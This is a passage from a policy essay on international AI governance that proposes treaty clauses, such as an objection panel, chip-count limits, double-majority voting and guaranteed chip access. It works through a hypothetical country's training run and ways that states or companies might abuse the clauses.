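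The right to a review could be modelled on the process for removing names from the UN sanctions list for Islamic State and al-Qaeda. If an independent ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off after 60 days unless the whole sanctions committee agrees to keep it or a member refers the case to the Security Council. So that N can rely on such rights, the agreement should give them expressly to all states and make them irrevocable, as Articles 36 and 37 of the Vienna Convention allow. Even with these rights, officials can answer every comment without changing anything, and a small foreign ministry may have nobody able to write one.

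> A state may file a reasoned objection within 30 days to a limit or to the refusal of a project. It must show that the decision discriminates unjustifiably or is stricter than safety requires, and offer an alternative that is at least as safe. Three independent experts rule within 30 days of the objection. The project may not start before they rule. The Executive Council may then overturn the ruling within a week, but only by consensus. A non-party may use the procedure if it agrees in writing to accept inspection and the ruling.

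The panel and the equivalent alternative come from the South Pacific fisheries agreement, which lets an objector apply its own measure while the panel works. If that measure is a mistake, some fish are lost and the members can correct it next season. A finished AI model could be much harder to undo, so this clause makes the objector wait for the panel's ruling. The rule for overturning a ruling comes from the WTO, where a panel's report stands unless every member agrees to reject it or a party appeals. Washington and Beijing could overturn a ruling only by acting together.

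The hardest problem is deciding whether two measures are equivalent. A fisheries panel can compare them in tonnes, but danger from AI has no common unit. Independent experts are also scarce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, so many of the people who could judge a project will have worked for a company with an interest in the result. The panel would also need its own budget, because under the draft the Council's members fund the technical body.

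> *Limits on objecting.* No state may object to the ban on superintelligence. A state that controls more than 10,000 H100-class chips may not use the objection procedure. The count includes all chips on its territory and any that its companies own or rent abroad. The 10,000-chip limit falls as algorithms improve.

As the earlier probability example showed, an exemption adds little risk if the state receiving it cannot build the dangerous system. At the speed assumed for N's cluster, 10,000 chips would need about three days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but more than nine months to reach 10²⁶. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find data centres of around 10,000 chips, but are less sure that they can find smaller ones.

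The IAEA offers a partial model because it reserves board seats for the members that currently have the most advanced nuclear technology. A state's status can therefore change with its capability, whereas the NPT determines status by a fixed date. Under this clause, though, states would lose rights as they became more capable. India and France would be over the limit and would surely complain. N might soon be over it too. If the limit fell by a factor of three each year, N's 4,000 chips would exceed it after about ten months.

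> Under a double-majority rule, a change to a training limit needs the approval of a majority of the states whose developers have trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and a majority of all other parties.

This rule follows the Montreal Protocol. If only the United States and China had such developers, a majority of the two would require both, so each would keep its veto, but they could no longer change the limits without other countries' support. Once a third country qualified, any two of the three could outvote the other.

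Deadlock would favour states that want looser rules, because an unchanged limit allows more capable models as algorithms improve. The drafters could reverse this by making the limit fall each year in line with measured progress, unless majorities in both groups voted to stop the cut. That would suit a government that fears AI, but N would then need majorities in both groups to keep the limit unchanged.

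> *Guaranteed access.* A state that declares its clusters and admits inspectors may buy permitted chips, rent computing power and use approved models on the same terms as a party. A supplier's government may suspend this access only for stated safety reasons, which the affected state may challenge before the panel.

Like the Montreal Protocol, this clause treats a non-party that obeys the limits as a party in trade. Belfield would also make access to chips the main reason to accept oversight, and wants an international agency to promote access as well as monitor compliance. The MIRI draft lets parties buy chips from one another but gives nobody a right to use a model that another party trained.

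Access could be worth a great deal. Forethought points out that AI creates value only alongside factories, workers and local know-how, most of which are outside the United States, and that competition between AI companies may keep prices down. Even with the clause, a government could cut off a model overnight, as the United States did in June 2026, while the panel would take weeks to respond. It would help if the parties kept a reserve of approved models and some computing power in a neutral country, much as the IAEA keeps reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their normal supply. They would have to guard the models against theft and replace outdated ones.

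### Country N's project under these clauses

Suppose the agreement and all five clauses are in force, and N is still a non-party. N needs nobody's legal permission to train its language model, but it uses the objection procedure because it wants to be able to replace its chips and does not want anyone to attack its cluster.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | N gives notice of a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and accepts inspection and a ruling on this project |
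| 6 March | The technical body refuses, because the run exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 16 March | N objects and proposes monitored training |
| 15 April | The panel allows the run in stages |
| 22 April | The Council's week to overturn the ruling ends |
| 24 April | Training starts with inspectors present |
| 1 May | The run reaches 10²⁴ FLOP and stops for tests |
| 6 May | Training resumes |
| 13 May | The run reaches 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and N has the model it needs |

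N argues that people elsewhere may keep using larger models, and that one more model the size of DeepSeek-V3 adds no new danger. Instead of the ceiling, N offers to admit inspectors, leave out training data on hacking and biological weapons, and keep the finished model inside the facility until the panel agrees to its release. It also promises to use only techniques at least a year old.

The age of the techniques matters because algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, as assumed earlier, 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with last year's techniques produces about as capable a model as 10²⁴ FLOP with this year's. N can therefore claim that its plan is no more dangerous than a training run at the ceiling. But that pace is only an average. Scher and colleagues cite a finding that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed about sevenfold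 by itself.

If the two runs would produce equally capable models, N also has to explain why it doesn't do the smaller one with newer techniques. Its best answer is that it wants a model that is good at its own languages rather than at everything. To test that claim, the panel tells N to pause after every 10²⁴ FLOP while inspectors compare the model's dangerous abilities with those of an open model of similar size. N may continue only if its model is no more dangerous than the open one and still performs poorly in N's languages.

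In this example N gets its model with two-thirds of the planned computation, in 73 days instead of 22. Another panel might have rejected the plan, or the tests on 1 May might have ended it. N also gives up some legal protection, because the parties could use countermeasures if it ignored a ruling it had promised to obey. N should therefore make a promise that covers only this project and has an end date.

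### How states and companies might abuse the clauses

An American developer might ship 100,000 chips to N and try to train there under N's exemption. That would take N far over the chip limit, so N could not object on the developer's behalf. The earlier ruling would not help either, if it covered only N's own project and cluster. The parties would probably notice the move in time, since the MIRI draft requires them to give 14 days' notice of chip transfers and update their lists of clusters every 90 days. To try to stay under the limit, a company could instead put 9,000 chips in each of ten small countries and link them, so the chip count should treat linked clusters as one, wherever they are.

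The United States and China could not use the objection procedure, but they might still exempt their favourite projects from the ceiling by agreeing not to veto each other's exceptions. Either country can veto exceptions made by the technical body, so such a deal would remove that check. The panel should therefore be able to review these exceptions at any party's request.

A great power might also call a training run military. Schwab and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act excludes systems meant only for military, defence or national security purposes, and that similar exclusions recur in the other jurisdictions they studied. An agreement with the same exclusion could exempt even the most dangerous projects. Without the exclusion, a great power could still break the rules. Finke assumes that no party can switch off another's chips, and expects the great powers to comply mainly to protect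 their reputations. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install off switches in each other's clusters, which would be a much stronger safeguard than any right to object.

Patrons could also buy votes under the double majority. Suppose the agreement has 150 parties, two of which have developers above 10²⁶ FLOP. A change needs 75 votes from the other 148. If 77 of them support it, a patron can defeat it by persuading three to switch. The danger is real. In 2006 the economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that American aid to a country rose by 59 per cent when it joined the UN Security Council for a two-year term.

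Requiring a larger majority would make it even cheaper to block a change. A secret ballot would keep a patron from checking how a country it had paid voted, but it would also keep citizens from checking how their own government voted. Guaranteed access to chips might help more, because a country that can lose its chips only for safety reasons is harder to threaten, though offers of aid could still sway its vote.

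Speed is the most serious problem. If N started its 22-day run on the day it objected, it would finish about a week before the panel had to rule. Even the MIRI draft's deadlines are too long. A party has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint, five days to explain itself, and another 24 hours to admit inspectors once the Council orders an inspection. In that time N's cluster could perform 10²⁴ operations, and one ten times larger could perform 10²⁵.

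The ban on starting early therefore needs penalties. The panel should be able to suspend a state's access to chips and order it to seal or delete a model it trained too soon. Sealing or deleting the model would be useless if the state had already published it, and both penalties would depend on someone detecting the training run. Belfield describes one detection method, in which auditors send cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with undeclared work.

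If the panel is late through no fault of N's, N could start training with inspectors present but would have to stop at 10²⁴ FLOP until the panel ruled. Otherwise an opponent could defeat any objection by delaying the ruling.

### Why the United States and China might accept or refuse

Washington and Beijing might accept these clauses because they would get inspectors into N's cluster, which an embargo alone would not do. A panel would cost less than sanctions and be far less dangerous than a military strike. It could also protect each power from the other. If a state friendly to China planned a large training run, the United States might prefer a panel of independent experts to a private deal between that state and Beijing.

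The two states with the largest models would also keep most of their power. Together they could overturn any ruling, and each could block a change to the limits as long as no other state had models that large. Trager and colleagues observe that powerful states may refuse to join an organisation that gives them no special influence, while less advanced states worry about exclusion. These clauses offer something to both groups.

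The main reason to refuse the objection clause is that one wrong ruling by the panel might be irreversible. The MIRI draft lets either great power stop a medium-sized training run alone, but under the clause it would need the other's help to stop a run the panel had approved. If thirty countries like N won exemptions, there would be 120,000 chips to monitor in thirty places.

Secrecy is another obstacle. Evidence against a project may come from spies, and a government may choose to lose the case rather than reveal its source. The experts would also need to know how efficient the latest algorithms are, which leading companies want to keep secret. The IAEA lets governments brief its director general and a few staff in private, and the panel could allow this too, but N would then have to answer evidence it could not see.

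The great powers would therefore probably strike out the panel first. They would give up much less by adopting notice and comment, which they could do even before any treaty exists. For example, they could publish a draft definition of the incidents that their new communication channel covers and give other governments thirty days to respond.
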